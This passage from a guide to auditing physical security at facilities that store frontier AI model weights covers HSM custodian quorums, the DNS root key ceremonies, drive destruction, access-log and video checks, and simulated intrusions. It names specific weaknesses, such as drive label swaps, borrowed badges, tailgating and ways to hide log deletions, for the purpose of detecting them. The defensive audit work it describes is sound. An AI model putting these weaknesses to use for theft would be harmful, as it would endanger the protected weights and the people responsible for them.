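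A higher quorum makes theft harder but also makes the site more likely to lock itself out. If each of the eight custodians is reachable 80% of the time, independently of the others, the site would be unable to reach a quorum of three 0.12% of the time and a quorum of five 5.6% of the time. This is one reason sites choose low quorums and write emergency procedures, which the assessor also has to audit.

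The HSM also has to resist someone who attacks the device instead of the custodians. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels of physical protection:

- Level 1 requires only production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage.
- Level 3 adds a stronger enclosure, and the device erases its secrets if someone opens a cover or door.
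- Level 4 surrounds the device with protection that detects an attack from any direction and triggers erasure.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but sets no level for the HSMs that protect keys to the weights. The assessor should look up the HSM's certificate on NIST's public list and check that the hardware and firmware versions listed there match those of the device in the rack, because the certificate may not cover an updated device.

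Cards and spare HSMs belong in tamper-evident bags with printed serial numbers. Two people sign the bag when they seal it, and someone other than its holder records the number. At the next opening, the assessor should check the number before inspecting the seal, because an intact bag with the wrong number means someone has opened the old bag and put the contents in a new one.

### Can one person assemble a quorum?

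To find out, the assessor interviews all eight custodians and lists who else could get at each card.

| Custodian | Employer | Where the card is | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | Office safe | C |
| B | Developer | Office safe | C |
| C | Developer | Bank deposit box | A |
| D | Developer | Office safe | E |
| E | Developer | Safe at home | D |
| F | Operator | Guardroom safe | G |
| G | Operator | Guardroom safe | F |
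| H | Law firm | Law firm's safe | A colleague |

Unlocking the hardware security module (HSM) is supposed to take three people, each with a card, but one person could get three cards in two ways. Anyone who can open the office safe can reach the cards of A, B and D. C is the deputy for both A and B, so C also has three cards whenever those two are away. Five custodians work for the developer, and a senior manager there could tell any three of them to turn up. The operator is less of a risk because it has only two cards, one short of a quorum.

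A good rule is that no person, safe or employer should be able to supply more than m − 1 cards, which is two in this case. To meet it, the developer would have to move at least one card out of the office safe, give A or B another deputy, and replace three of its own custodians with outsiders. PINs help only if the custodians keep them secret, so the assessor should check whether any are written down in the safe.

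The assessor then tests the HSM itself, or an identical spare. It should refuse two cards, two cards with one presented twice, and any set that includes a retired card. The assessor also asks whether resetting the device erases the master key. If the key survives, someone could defeat the quorum by resetting the device and enrolling new cards.

When a custodian leaves or loses a card, issuing one replacement may not be enough, because old shares of a secret still work with each other after the site has issued new ones. The site should destroy the old set in front of witnesses, and replace the master key if the missing shares are enough to rebuild it.

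### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The best public example of divided custody is the root key of the domain-name system, the internet directory that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Operators sign entries in the directory so that computers can detect forgeries, and trust in those signatures starts from this single key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after the key through an affiliate that runs the functions known as IANA.

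IANA keeps the root key in HSMs at two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 58 numbered ceremonies between June 2010 and July 2025, usually four a year. In a typical ceremony, IANA uses the root key to sign the working keys that will protect the top of the directory for the next three months.

| Role | What the person controls |
|---|---|
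| Ceremony administrator | Runs the ceremony, but needs a witness to enter the ceremony room or safe room |
| Internal witness | Accompanies the administrator |
| Safe controllers | Know the combinations of the safes |
| Crypto officers, seven for each facility | Hold keys to deposit boxes that contain the HSM cards |
| Recovery key share holders, seven in all | Hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups |

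APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a first-hand account by one of the outside key holders, describes two safes, one for a laptop and the hardware security modules (HSMs) and the other for the deposit boxes. Safe controllers open the safes, and at least three officers unlock their boxes, take out their cards and activate an HSM. The officers take home only the keys to the boxes, so a burglar who stole all seven keys would still have to get into the building, the safe room and the safe.

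IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations unconnected with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that manages the working keys. At least three must stay while the HSM is active. The policy also sets every card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it. This is reasonable because the safes and the people provide the protection, but an assessor would be wrong to count the PIN as an extra safeguard.

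Any five of the seven recovery holders can rebuild the key that protects the backups, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. Sites that hold weights should require the same yearly proof. The eight custodians could all show their cards on the same day, so that nobody can lend a card to a colleague who has lost one.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires at least four layers of physical security around the signing equipment unless two trusted people are watching it. Staff must announce each entry in advance, and IANA treats an unannounced entry or any loss of contact with the monitoring system as an intrusion.

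Each ceremony follows a written script. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the proposed script for the ceremony on 12 August 2026, the copy annotated during the ceremony, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. Anyone can compare the two scripts and check any differences against the video. Most developers would not publish such material about their own HSMs, but they could keep the same records for the assessor.

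An independent accounting firm audits the system every year. The audit for the period to 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception (IANA, 2026). ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023 explains that the accountants examine management's own assertion about its controls. A clean result therefore needs the same caution as a clean SOC 2 report.

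### A jammed safe and a pandemic

The run of clean audits includes 2020, when the ceremonies went wrong twice. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff were replacing safe locks that the manufacturer would soon stop supporting. One old lock failed and the safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault did not endanger the safe's contents. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) pointed out that ICANN could also have moved the ceremony to its replica facility in Culpeper.

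A locksmith drilled into the safe using the manufacturer's recommended method. APNIC reports that the job took two days rather than the few hours planned. Three officers, the minimum required, were able to stay, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February.

The jammed lock was a problem of access rather than theft, but it also showed that a locksmith with the right tools can get into a safe without the combination. An assessor should ask who can order a safe drilled, who has to watch, and whether anyone checks the bag numbers afterwards. The assessor should also list when the makers of the site's locks and HSMs will end support. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) reports that Verisign had to change its HSMs for this reason in 2025.

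A few weeks after the drilling, the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. InfoQ (2020) reported a plan for ICANN's Californian staff, possibly with a locksmith, to force open the deposit boxes. In the end, four outside key holders sent their deposit-box keys to the staff, who acted for them at the ceremony on 23 April (as announced in Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The staff signed keys for three quarters instead of one, which put off the next ceremony until February 2021.

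For that ceremony, one organisation's staff held four deposit-box keys when three were enough. This was a sensible response, and ICANN announced it openly. But within weeks, a quorum that had been spread across separate organisations could be formed by one employer's staff. At the example site, the assessor should draw up a second custodian table for the arrangements that apply in an emergency, including one that a thief on the staff might cause.

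### What carries over to weights

Outside custodians, written scripts, numbered bags and yearly proof of possession would all work for the HSM that protects a model, but a quorum could not be constantly present. The August 2026 ceremony was scheduled for four hours, and four ceremonies of that length take 16 hours a year. Weights are in use for most of the year's 8,760 hours, and three custodians cannot come in every time a server restarts overnight. Verisign's working key, which an HSM uses every day to sign the root of the directory, is a closer parallel.

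The hardware security module (HSM) that protects the weights should require a quorum of custodians for rare actions, such as resetting the HSM, copying its master key, replacing a custodian or approving a new server. It handles all other requests from approved machines automatically. The assessor should ask for a list of everything the HSM will do without a quorum, because someone who controls an approved server may be able to get the weights decrypted without any custodian knowing.

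The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise these rare actions, with an emphasis on operations that involve weights or the keys protecting them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with SenL-5 vetting. The draft calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a key or having software block the action until the second person approves.

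The organisation decides which actions are on the list, so the assessor should check that the list includes the four above and writing weights to removable drives. The assessor then has one administrator attempt each action alone on a test system. The administrator should also try to create a second account and use it to approve their own request.

A more basic difference is that ICANN can replace the root key, whereas a developer has no way to make stolen weights useless. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) describes the emergency plan for replacing the key if it is stolen or lost. In the planned replacement now under way, IANA generated a new key in April 2024. The switch took place on 11 October 2026, and the old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. This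 process is slow, but once it is complete, a thief can no longer use the old key to forge entries that computers will trust.

### Following one drive to the shredder

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking and destruction of retired hardware. A chain of custody is a record of who had an item at every moment. RAND gives this only one line, so the assessor has to work out the steps. Suppose a storage drive in the example hall fails on Tuesday 3 March.

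| Step | Record | What the assessor matches |
|---|---|---|
| Server flags the fault | Electronic serial number, rack and slot | The drive register |
| Technician pulls the drive | Work order and escort's name | Serial number on the label with the electronic one |
| Technician and escort bag it | Bag number, serial number, two signatures | Time of sealing with time of removal |
| Drive waits in a locked bin | Bin log | Every bag in the bin with the log |
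| Contractor collects it | Receipt listing each bag | Bags collected with bags logged |
| Contractor shreds it | Certificate listing each serial number | The drive register and the receipt |

The label is the weak point, because a technician could move it from the failed drive to a blank one and send the blank one to the shredder, and every record would still match. If the drive still responds, connecting it just before shredding will reveal its electronic serial number and expose the swap. If it is dead, the label may be the only way to identify it. The safest solution is to shred drives on site, in front of two people, within hours of removal. This also avoids storing them in a bin and transporting them elsewhere. The assessor should watch one drive being shredded and inspect the fragments, because a shredder built for hard disks may leave a small memory chip intact.

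Tracing one drive shows whether the procedure works, but the assessor should account for every drive that left a rack during the year. Suppose 40 did. Destruction certificates cover 31, and six are in the bin awaiting destruction. Two went back to the manufacturer under warranty because nobody had told the purchasing department that failed drives must stay on site. The last is missing, and a random sample of ten drives would probably not have included it.

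If the missing drive held encrypted weights, the thief also needs the key to read them. The old key will still open that drive even if the developer changes the key on the remaining ones, so the developer has to re-encrypt the remaining copies and then destroy every copy of the old key, including those in backups. The developer also has to show that encryption was switched on for the missing drive.

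The time between removal and destruction also matters. RAND asks for 90 days of video from computing facilities, so if the contractor empties the bin twice a year, the footage of a removal may be gone before anyone sees the certificate. IANA erased two of its HSMs in Culpeper in October 2016 but did not destroy them until May 2019. IANA's inventory has to include such retired equipment and record how staff erased or destroyed it, and the same rule would be good for drives.

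### When weights travel by courier

At SL5, some drives holding weights have to leave the building. The draft keeps weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each in a single facility, and limits how fast data can leave them. It doesn't specify the limit, but at one megabyte per second, the 2.1 TB example model would take about 24 days to transfer. Larger transfers therefore go on encrypted media, for which Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" without defining them.

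This makes the courier part of the audit, which could involve many deliveries. The draft gives the speculative example of training across several sites that exchange updates on physical media every day. If two sites each sent one drive a day, there would be 730 deliveries a year. The assessor should check every delivery, using software to match the bag and serial numbers at each end.

IANA's rules for moving new root keys cover some of what the SL5 draft leaves out. Only IANA staff in trusted roles may carry the keys, in signed and sealed bags. When temporary shares of a protecting key must be moved too, IANA splits them between several people so that no courier can rebuild that key alone. If anyone loses track of a package on the way, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it.

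IANA can easily follow that last rule, because a new key protects nothing yet and staff can generate another. Weights are valuable before they leave the building, so the developer needs a way to make a lost drive useless. It can encrypt each delivery with a key made for that journey and keep the key at the sending site. The sender releases the key only after staff at the receiving site confirm the bag and serial numbers. The key is 32 bytes, so it easily fits through the restricted network. If the drive does not arrive, the sender destroys the key.

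For every delivery, the assessor can check that the key was released only after the drive was received by comparing the time on the signed receipt with the release time in the HSM's log. A key released before the receipt is an exception even if the drive arrived safely, because the courier could have read the drive if someone had passed on the key. After delivery, the drive is another copy of the weights, so the receiving site adds it to its register and has to account for it until it is shredded.

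## Auditing access logs and video

The badge tests show how the doors worked while the assessor was on site. For the rest of the year, the main evidence is the log of 200,000 door events and whatever video the site has kept.

### What a door event records

The PACS Modernization Working Group recommends that each log entry record what happened, when and where, which device reported it, the outcome, and whose credential was used. If access was denied, the entry should also include the reason.

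A log entry for an accepted badge shows that a credential was at a reader at a certain time and that the system unlocked the door. It doesn't show who was carrying the badge, whether they went in, who followed them or what they did inside. Some doors also have a switch in the frame that records each opening, but not how many people walk through.

Cheh, Thakore and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating*, warn that access logs do not capture all the movement of people in a building. For example, they miss people who tailgate, which means following an authorised person through a door without presenting a badge. RAND recommends video and access logging so that every entry and exit is traceable, but an access log can't trace someone who doesn't use a badge or correctly identify someone who uses another person's.

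### Testing in two directions

An assessor can pick an entry in the log and look for the approval behind it, which accountants call vouching. This finds visits that should not have happened, such as one by a contractor a week after her contract ended. The assessor can also start from evidence outside the log, such as a work order, and look for the matching entry, which accountants call tracing. This can find people missing from the log.

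No sample drawn from the log, however large, can find those people.

| Evidence outside the log | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Work order for a repair in the hall | An entry by the named technician before the repair |
| Alarm from a switch inside a server's case | Somebody in the hall when the case opened |
| Guards' shift roster | The patrolling guard's badge at each door |
| Login at a server console | That person's entry, with no exit yet |
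| Video of someone walking in | An entry within a few seconds |

Suppose the developer's ticket system lists 900 jobs in the hall during the year, and the log has a matching entry for 894. Four of the other six were repairs that technicians did remotely. In the fifth, a technician carrying a heavy server followed a colleague in. In the sixth, the technician had left his badge at home and borrowed one, so the log recorded his entry under someone else's name.

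The assessor should take this evidence from systems that the badge administrators do not control. Otherwise, someone who deletes a door event might delete the server alarm as well.

Mavroeidis, Vishi and Jøsang (2018), in *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection*, tried this kind of cross-checking on ten staged scenarios in a University of Oslo building. In one, a man entered late in the evening with a colleague, using only the colleague's card, so the door log had no entry for him. He then opened a third person's office with a passcode he had apparently watched that person type, and took a flash drive.

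Two other records exposed him. A device had joined the wireless network near the entrance under his credentials, and he had to use his own card to leave because his colleague had already gone. The student investigating the case found a record of him leaving but none of him entering, then searched the 30 seconds before and after the network connection and found a record of the colleague's card being used.

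The students identified the insiders in every scenario after an hour of training. This is encouraging, but in the case above the student knew from the start which office the thief had entered. If the thief had left his phone at home and followed his colleague out again, the remaining clue would have been that somebody opened the office while its owner was not in the building. Many data halls ban phones, which also removes the network clue, so console logins and server alarms matter more there.

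### Checking that the export is complete

Before testing any entries, the assessor must confirm that the exported file contains every event. Badge systems usually number their records. If the first record of the year is 1,000,001 and the last is 1,200,000, the file should have 200,000 lines. If it has 199,940, the assessor asks where the other 60 are.

In a colocation building, the operator may number the events from all tenants' doors in a single series, so the developer's export will have many gaps that were not caused by deletion. The operator can fill these gaps by adding the missing record numbers and their times, without the other tenants' names or doors. Deleting the newest records leaves no gap, so the assessor presents a badge just before the export and confirms that this event is the last line.

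A door reader can stop working without leaving a gap in the log's numbering, but software can list the longest period without events at each door. If a staff door that usually logs 250 events a day has none from 10:00 to 15:00 on a Tuesday, the assessor looks for a repair ticket and asks how people got in. If a guard kept a paper list during the outage, the assessor checks every name on it.

The assessor also checks the clocks at all five doors by presenting a badge at each and comparing the logged times with a reliable clock. This measures only the current error, while the record of past corrections shows how far each clock drifted earlier in the year. The PACS Modernization Working Group recommends synchronising the door clocks with the central software and logging every time correction. A log kept in local time also repeats an hour when the clocks go back in autumn, so someone may appear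 to leave before arriving.

### Checking that nobody could alter it

The assessor next lists everyone who can change or delete log records. The list should include database administrators and the software vendor, who may be able to edit the database without opening the badge software.

RAND recommends immutable backup storage, especially for logs, so that nobody can change a record after the system has written it. If the site has such a backup, software can compare the whole year's export with it, line by line. The assessor also asks an administrator to try to edit a test record in both the system and the backup. The edit to the backup should fail, and both attempts should appear in a log that the administrator cannot edit.

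A site without such storage can link its daily logs with cryptographic hashes. Each night, software calculates a hash, H, from the day's log and the previous night's hash:

today's hash = H(today's log + yesterday's hash)

Changing one log line from March changes the hash for that day and for every day after it. An administrator could hide this by recalculating the chain, so someone outside the operator has to hold copies of some hashes. If the assessor received the hash for 30 June that night, they can recalculate the chain up to that date and compare the result to see whether anyone has since altered the logs from the first half of the year.

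Neither method helps if an administrator switches off logging before opening the door. The assessor then has to rely on tracing from outside evidence.

### Checking every event by rule

Once the export is complete and trustworthy, software can apply the same rules to all 200,000 events in minutes.

| Rule: flag the event if there is | What it may reveal | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An entry without an exit, or an exit without an entry | Tailgating | A fire drill |
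| One badge in two places at once | A copied or lent badge | A wrong clock |
| An entry after the holder left their employer | A badge nobody cancelled | An error in the leaving date |
| One person alone in the hall | A breach of the two-person rule | A second person who tailgated in |
| An entry without a work order | A visit nobody approved | An emergency repair with a late ticket |

NIST's examples of suspicious access, given under its monitoring control PE-6, include access outside working hours, repeated visits to areas a person does not normally use, unusually long stays and doors opened in the wrong order. Someone who badges into the hall without having badged into the building has opened doors in the wrong order.

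Software could also learn how each person normally moves and flag departures. Cheh, Thakore and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* that movement logs are a viable way to detect insiders, whom researchers have usually looked for only in computer activity. For a hall with 120 authorised people and probably no known thefts to learn from, fixed rules seem the better start. They are also easier to explain to staff who ask why the system flagged them.

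### A ten-line example

Suppose the example site follows the two-person rule, has readers on both sides of its doors, and allows a 30-second gap when a pair enters or leaves. The hall is empty before the first event. The assessor's software added the last column.

| Record | Time | Door | Badge | Direction | Badges inside afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:58 | 1 | 31 | In | 1 |
| 2 | 21:58 | 1 | 47 | In | 2 |
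| 3 | 22:40 | 2 | 12 | In | 3 |
| 4 | 22:52 | 1 | 31 | Out | 2 |
| 5 | 23:05 | 2 | 12 | Out | 1 |
| 6 | 23:31 | 1 | 58 | In | 2 |
| 7 | 23:50 | 1 | 31 | In | 3 |
| 8 | 00:10 | 1 | 58 | Out | 2 |
| 9 | 00:14 | 1 | 47 | Out | 1 |
| 10 | 00:14 | 1 | 31 | Out | 0 |

Every event looks valid, because all four badge holders are on the approved list, had a work order for that night and opened only doors they were authorised to use. An assessor who sampled three of these lines would pass them, and so would one who checked all ten separately.

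The breach appears only when the software counts the people inside. After the holder of badge 12 left at 23:05, the holder of badge 47 was alone until the holder of badge 58 arrived at 23:31. At one gigabyte per second, a person could copy 1.56 TB in those 26 minutes, about three-quarters of the example model.

A wrong clock would change this result. If door 2's clock was 30 minutes slow, badge 12 really entered at 23:10 and left at 23:35, and badge 47 was alone from 22:52 to 23:10 instead. An assessor who had not checked the clocks would ask for the wrong footage.

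The software also counts badges, not people. If one engineer carried both badges through door 1 at 21:58, the log would look the same, but she would have been alone until 22:40. The assessor needs video or a sensor that counts people to rule that out.

### Working through a thousand flags

If the rules flag 0.5% of the 200,000 events, someone has to explain 1,000 cases. The times below are guesses, but they show roughly how much work this takes.

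| How the reviewer settles the case | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other records | 800 | 5 | 67 |
| By asking the person or their manager | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| By watching video | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 167 |

That is about four weeks' work for one person, which is reasonable for a hall holding frontier weights. If the rules flagged 5% of events, the work would take most of a working year.

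The site should do this work weekly, while people still remember what happened and the video still exists. About 19 cases would come up each week, and checking them would take a little over three hours. The assessor can then rerun the rules to confirm that the site's list is complete, read the outcomes, and concentrate on the 200 cases that the site did not settle from other records.

If one of the 1,000 cases is a theft and the other 999 are harmless, a reviewer who has already written "forgot to badge out" 300 times will tend to write it for the theft too. Adding a few invented cases shows whether reviewers are still paying attention. A supervisor can use the same method to measure an assessor's miss rate.

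Sites can also reduce the number of flags by loosening the rules. Raising the time a person may spend alone from 30 seconds to ten minutes would remove many flags, but it would also give an insider time to copy 600 gigabytes. The assessor should ask for the history of changes to the rules. A better way to reduce flags is to fix their causes. If 400 flags come from one exit reader that people walk past, the site should move the reader.

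### Auditing the site's own reviews

Under PE-6, a site reviews its access logs at an interval it chooses and after certain events, and coordinates the results with its incident response team. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires a review at least once a month, according to Cloudaware's *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access (L)(M)(H)*.

In the version by Ross and Pillitteri, the assessor determines whether the site has defined a review interval, keeps to it and responds to incidents. A site might pass with 12 signed forms marked "no anomalies". A better test is to run the rules on a month the site has already reviewed. If the rules flag 80 events in March and the site's form for March lists none, the reviewer either did not look or had no practical way to find them.

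The assessor also checks what the site did about the events it found. Under SPARTA's *PE-6(4)*, guidance for protecting spacecraft, testing of a vehicle stops if someone opens a door without a matching work order, and staff then inspect the hardware and check for planted software. In a data centre, it would be reasonable to take the affected server out of service until someone has inspected it, especially if one person was alone with it while its case was open, though stopping a whole data hall for every late work order would be excessive.

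### Matching video to the log

For a flagged event, the reviewer watches the footage from a minute before to a minute after, counts the people going through the door and compares each face with the badge holder's photograph. The assessor should also pick random stretches of video, count everyone who walks in and look for each of them in the log. This can find tailgaters whom the flagging rules missed.

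Five door cameras record 43,800 hours of footage a year, so nobody can watch it all. NIST's video control, PE-6(3), requires the site to review and keep recordings, but not to watch the cameras live. The site chooses how often to review the recordings and how long to keep them.

Before relying on the video, the assessor checks each camera's recordings for gaps and compares a still image from each available month to see whether the view has changed. A camera knocked out of position may have been filming a wall for months. The camera and door clocks also have to agree, or the assessor may match the footage to the wrong badge.

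Door cameras show who entered but not what they did at the racks. SPARTA's guidance calls for video that marks the time whenever someone opens an access panel or connects a test cable. A data centre operator could come close to this with a camera in each aisle and electronic rack locks that log each opening.

### How long to keep the footage

If a site keeps video for the 90 days that RAND asks for, an auditor who comes once a year can see footage from only about a quarter of that year. If the access log shows that someone was alone in the data hall in April, an auditor who discovers this in December will have no footage of what that person did.

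RAND's 90-day retention period, read literally, also applies to the access log. A site that deleted log entries after 90 days would have lost about 151,000 of the year's 200,000 events before the audit. The agreement to keep all logs until the audit ends should therefore cover the audit period from its first day.

Keeping video for longer is not very expensive. A camera recording at two megabits per second produces 7.9 TB a year, so 20 cameras would need about 158 TB, a modest amount for a company that trains frontier models. Keeping only short clips around each logged door event would be cheaper, but it would discard footage of people who are missing from the log, so the site should also keep clips of any movement at the doors.

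Even with four visits a year, a site that keeps video for 90 days would delete about a day's footage before each visit, because the visits would be just over 91 days apart. Keeping video for 100 days would close that gap. The site's own reviews also have to happen early enough to save footage before it is deleted. With monthly reviews, the oldest event is about 30 days old when someone looks at it, which leaves 60 days to find and save the footage if the site keeps video for 90 days.

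SPARTA's guidance is to keep the footage for the lifetime of the mission, because signs of tampering may surface only after launch. The same reasoning applies to a device planted in a server. A good compromise would be to keep footage of opened racks for as long as the hardware is in service and delete the rest after the audit.

### How well software detects tailgating

A door log and an existing camera are enough to build a tailgating detector. *Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (2022) describes one that uses a camera inside the room, facing the door. The software draws a box around each person in the picture and follows that person from frame to frame. It treats someone as being at the door when their box covers more than a set share, δ, of the door's box:

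(overlap of the two boxes) / (area of the door's box) > δ

Software that compares video with the badge log can flag a tailgater when two people enter but only one badge is recorded. If the counting threshold δ is too low, the software will count people who merely walk past the door, and if it is too high, the software may miss someone partly hidden behind a colleague. The method also requires the cameras and badge system to have synchronised clocks. It cannot detect a borrowed badge, because the video would show one person and the log would show one badge.

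Evidence on accuracy is limited. *Detection of Critical Number of People in Interlocked Doors* (2015) tested a microwave sensor that detects whether more than one person is standing between two interlocking doors. The sensor mistook two of 37 single people for more than one, and missed none of 26 pairs. With only 26 pairs, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and people trying to fool the sensor might evade it more often than the volunteers.

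If the example site has 90,000 entries a year, wrongly stopping two in 37 would mean about 4,900 false alarms a year. At an interlocking door, each person wrongly stopped would have to try again. If the alarms were reviewed afterwards instead, they would add nearly five times as many cases as all the other rules combined.

There seem to be no good published figures for how often people reviewing door video miss a tailgater. The assessor can get a rough estimate by having colleagues walk through in pairs on a single badge, on agreed days that the reviewers do not know about, and counting how many of these entries the reviewers fail to report.

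### Objections from staff and the law

Staff may reasonably object that these rules reveal when they take breaks and whom they work with. A manager could use the same data to check working hours or look for a reason to dismiss someone. A flag can also implicate the wrong person because it identifies a badge rather than whoever carried it, so nobody should be accused on the basis of the log alone.

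NIST notes that recording and keeping video may raise legal issues, especially in public places, but leaves the details to each organisation. European Union data protection law requires a stated purpose for collecting personal data and forbids keeping the data longer than that purpose requires. European regulators expect a stronger justification the longer a site keeps video, particularly beyond 72 hours. Facial recognition is subject to stricter limits. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in whether an employer may introduce technical systems that monitor staff.

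The case for keeping video for 90 days or more is strong inside a hall where 120 people can reach frontier weights, but much weaker in a shared corridor, where most people on camera work for other tenants. The developer should settle how long it can keep video before installing the system, because an audit plan that depends on a year of video will not work if a regulator or works council allows only a month.

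Some privacy safeguards barely weaken the audit. The software can replace names with codes and reveal a name only when a reviewer opens a flagged case. Rules such as "one person alone" work just as well on coded badges. An optional NIST control limits the personal details in visitor records to those the site needs. The operator can also agree in writing not to use the logs or video to measure job performance, and the assessor can check that promise by examining who searched the footage during the year and why.

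## Testing the site with simulated intrusions

A simulated intrusion is an authorised attempt to get past the site's physical controls. The assessor needs one to find out what a guard does when a stranger with a toolbox says he is expected, because the open tests described so far, such as checking whether a badge reader rejects a cancelled badge, don't show this.

| | Open test of one control | Covert attempt to enter | Full exercise against the guards |
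|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows | Everyone involved | A handful of people | Guards know the dates but not the plan |
| What it shows | Whether the control works when people use it as intended | What staff do when they expect nothing | Whether guards can stop a team in time |
| Main weakness | Staff are on their best behaviour | It covers a few moments at a few doors | Guards have had time to prepare |

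Because the assessor knows that a covert attempt took place, they can also check whether the door log, the video and the site's weekly review picked it up. For this to work, the people who review the logs must not hear about the attempt until they have finished their next review.

### What covert tests of US government guards found

The best public figures on simulated intrusions come from US government buildings. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes 27 covert tests at 14 buildings, in which investigators tried to carry in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Contract guards overseen by the Federal Protective Service found the item in 14 tests and missed it in 13 (48%).

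In 488 covert tests that FPS ran itself between 2020 and 2023, guards also missed the item about half the time. In earlier FPS tests, which GAO reported in 2010, guards found the item in only 18 of 53. GAO did not pick its 14 buildings at random and does not claim that they represent the rest. Even if it had picked them at random, 27 tests would only have narrowed the failure rate to between about 30% and 70%.

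Over the same four years, FPS guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items. That count leaves out the items they missed, so an auditor who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the screening worked well.

The results were worse at hospitals and clinics. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), investigators carried a knife longer than federal law allows into 30 medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and staff missed it every time. Only two of the 30 had metal detectors, and one of those was not in use. The other gave an alert, so it would have passed an announced test, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator.

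Hospitals try to be welcoming, and most of these hospitals had no equipment for finding weapons, so a data hall should do far better. The same method can be used to test data centres, although the hospitals' failure rates don't apply to them.

It is less clear that testing has led to improvement. Marroni (2024), in *Federal Facility Security*, told Congress that FPS was redesigning its initial training for guards, adding on-the-job training and collecting data on why guards failed. GAO then recommended better test data, training that matches the cause of each failure, and regular analysis of the results. In a May 2026 memo, FPS promised to document and analyse its covert tests but did not explain who would do the analysis or how. GAO still lists all of these recommendations as open. At the example site, the audit plan should give every failed test a named owner, a deadline and a retest date.

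### Exercises at nuclear sites

US nuclear power plants use "force-on-force" exercises to test whether guards could stop an armed team, which sending one or two people to slip past reception cannot show. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, to evaluate plant security with such exercises at least once every three years.

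A mock attack team tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and controllers enforce the rules. The NRC defines in advance the kind of attacker a plant must be able to defeat (the "design basis threat"), which gives the exercise a standard for passing.

The plant's staff know the dates beforehand, partly because a second set of guards has to protect the reactor during the exercise. The result therefore shows how the guards being tested perform when they are ready. A loss reveals a serious problem, but guards who win might still lose to an attack they don't expect, such as one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

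The mock attackers should also be independent of the guards they test. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade body hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also supplied the guards at many of the plants. The 2005 law required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in these exercises. A developer would create the same conflict by letting the operator's guard company run the tests.

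Few commercial data halls need exercises with mock gunfights. In a full exercise at the example site, a team could try to reach a marked rack while the guards respond, with the call to the police rehearsed but not made. A site that claims to withstand an armed break-in, which is on RAND's list of attacks, would need an exercise closer to those at nuclear sites.

### When the guards know the plan

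In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores weapons-grade uranium, took part in an exercise with four simulated attacks. They did better than computer simulations had predicted, and the government's site manager asked for an inquiry. The US Energy Department's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards had been allowed to see the computer simulations of the attacks shortly before the exercise, and considered the results unreliable.

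Current and former guards also told the inspectors about similar advance warnings going back to the 1980s. These recollections were much harder to check, but if they were accurate, years of good test results were very weak evidence of good security.

The Y-12 leak came to light because somebody compared the result with a prediction. An assessor can do the same by writing down, before the test, how far the testers are likely to get and why. The assessor should then investigate any surprisingly good result.

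At the example site, perhaps six people need to know about a covert attempt: the assessor, the controller who runs it, and one manager and one lawyer at each company. None of them should set the guards' shifts. The assessor records when each person learned of the plan and picks the night at random. Afterwards, the assessor compares the guard roster and patrol times for that night with those of the previous month. If an extra supervisor came in and the patrols doubled, someone probably leaked the plan.

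### Who can authorise a break-in

Just after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the courthouse of Dallas County, Iowa. They were testing its security for Coalfire, a company that the state's court administration had hired. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), they followed their procedure and waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter that described the job and gave the phone numbers of state employees who could confirm it.

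The deputies seemed satisfied until Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. One of the people named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. Leonard had the men arrested. They were charged with felony burglary and spent nearly 24 hours in custody before being released on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors later reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020.

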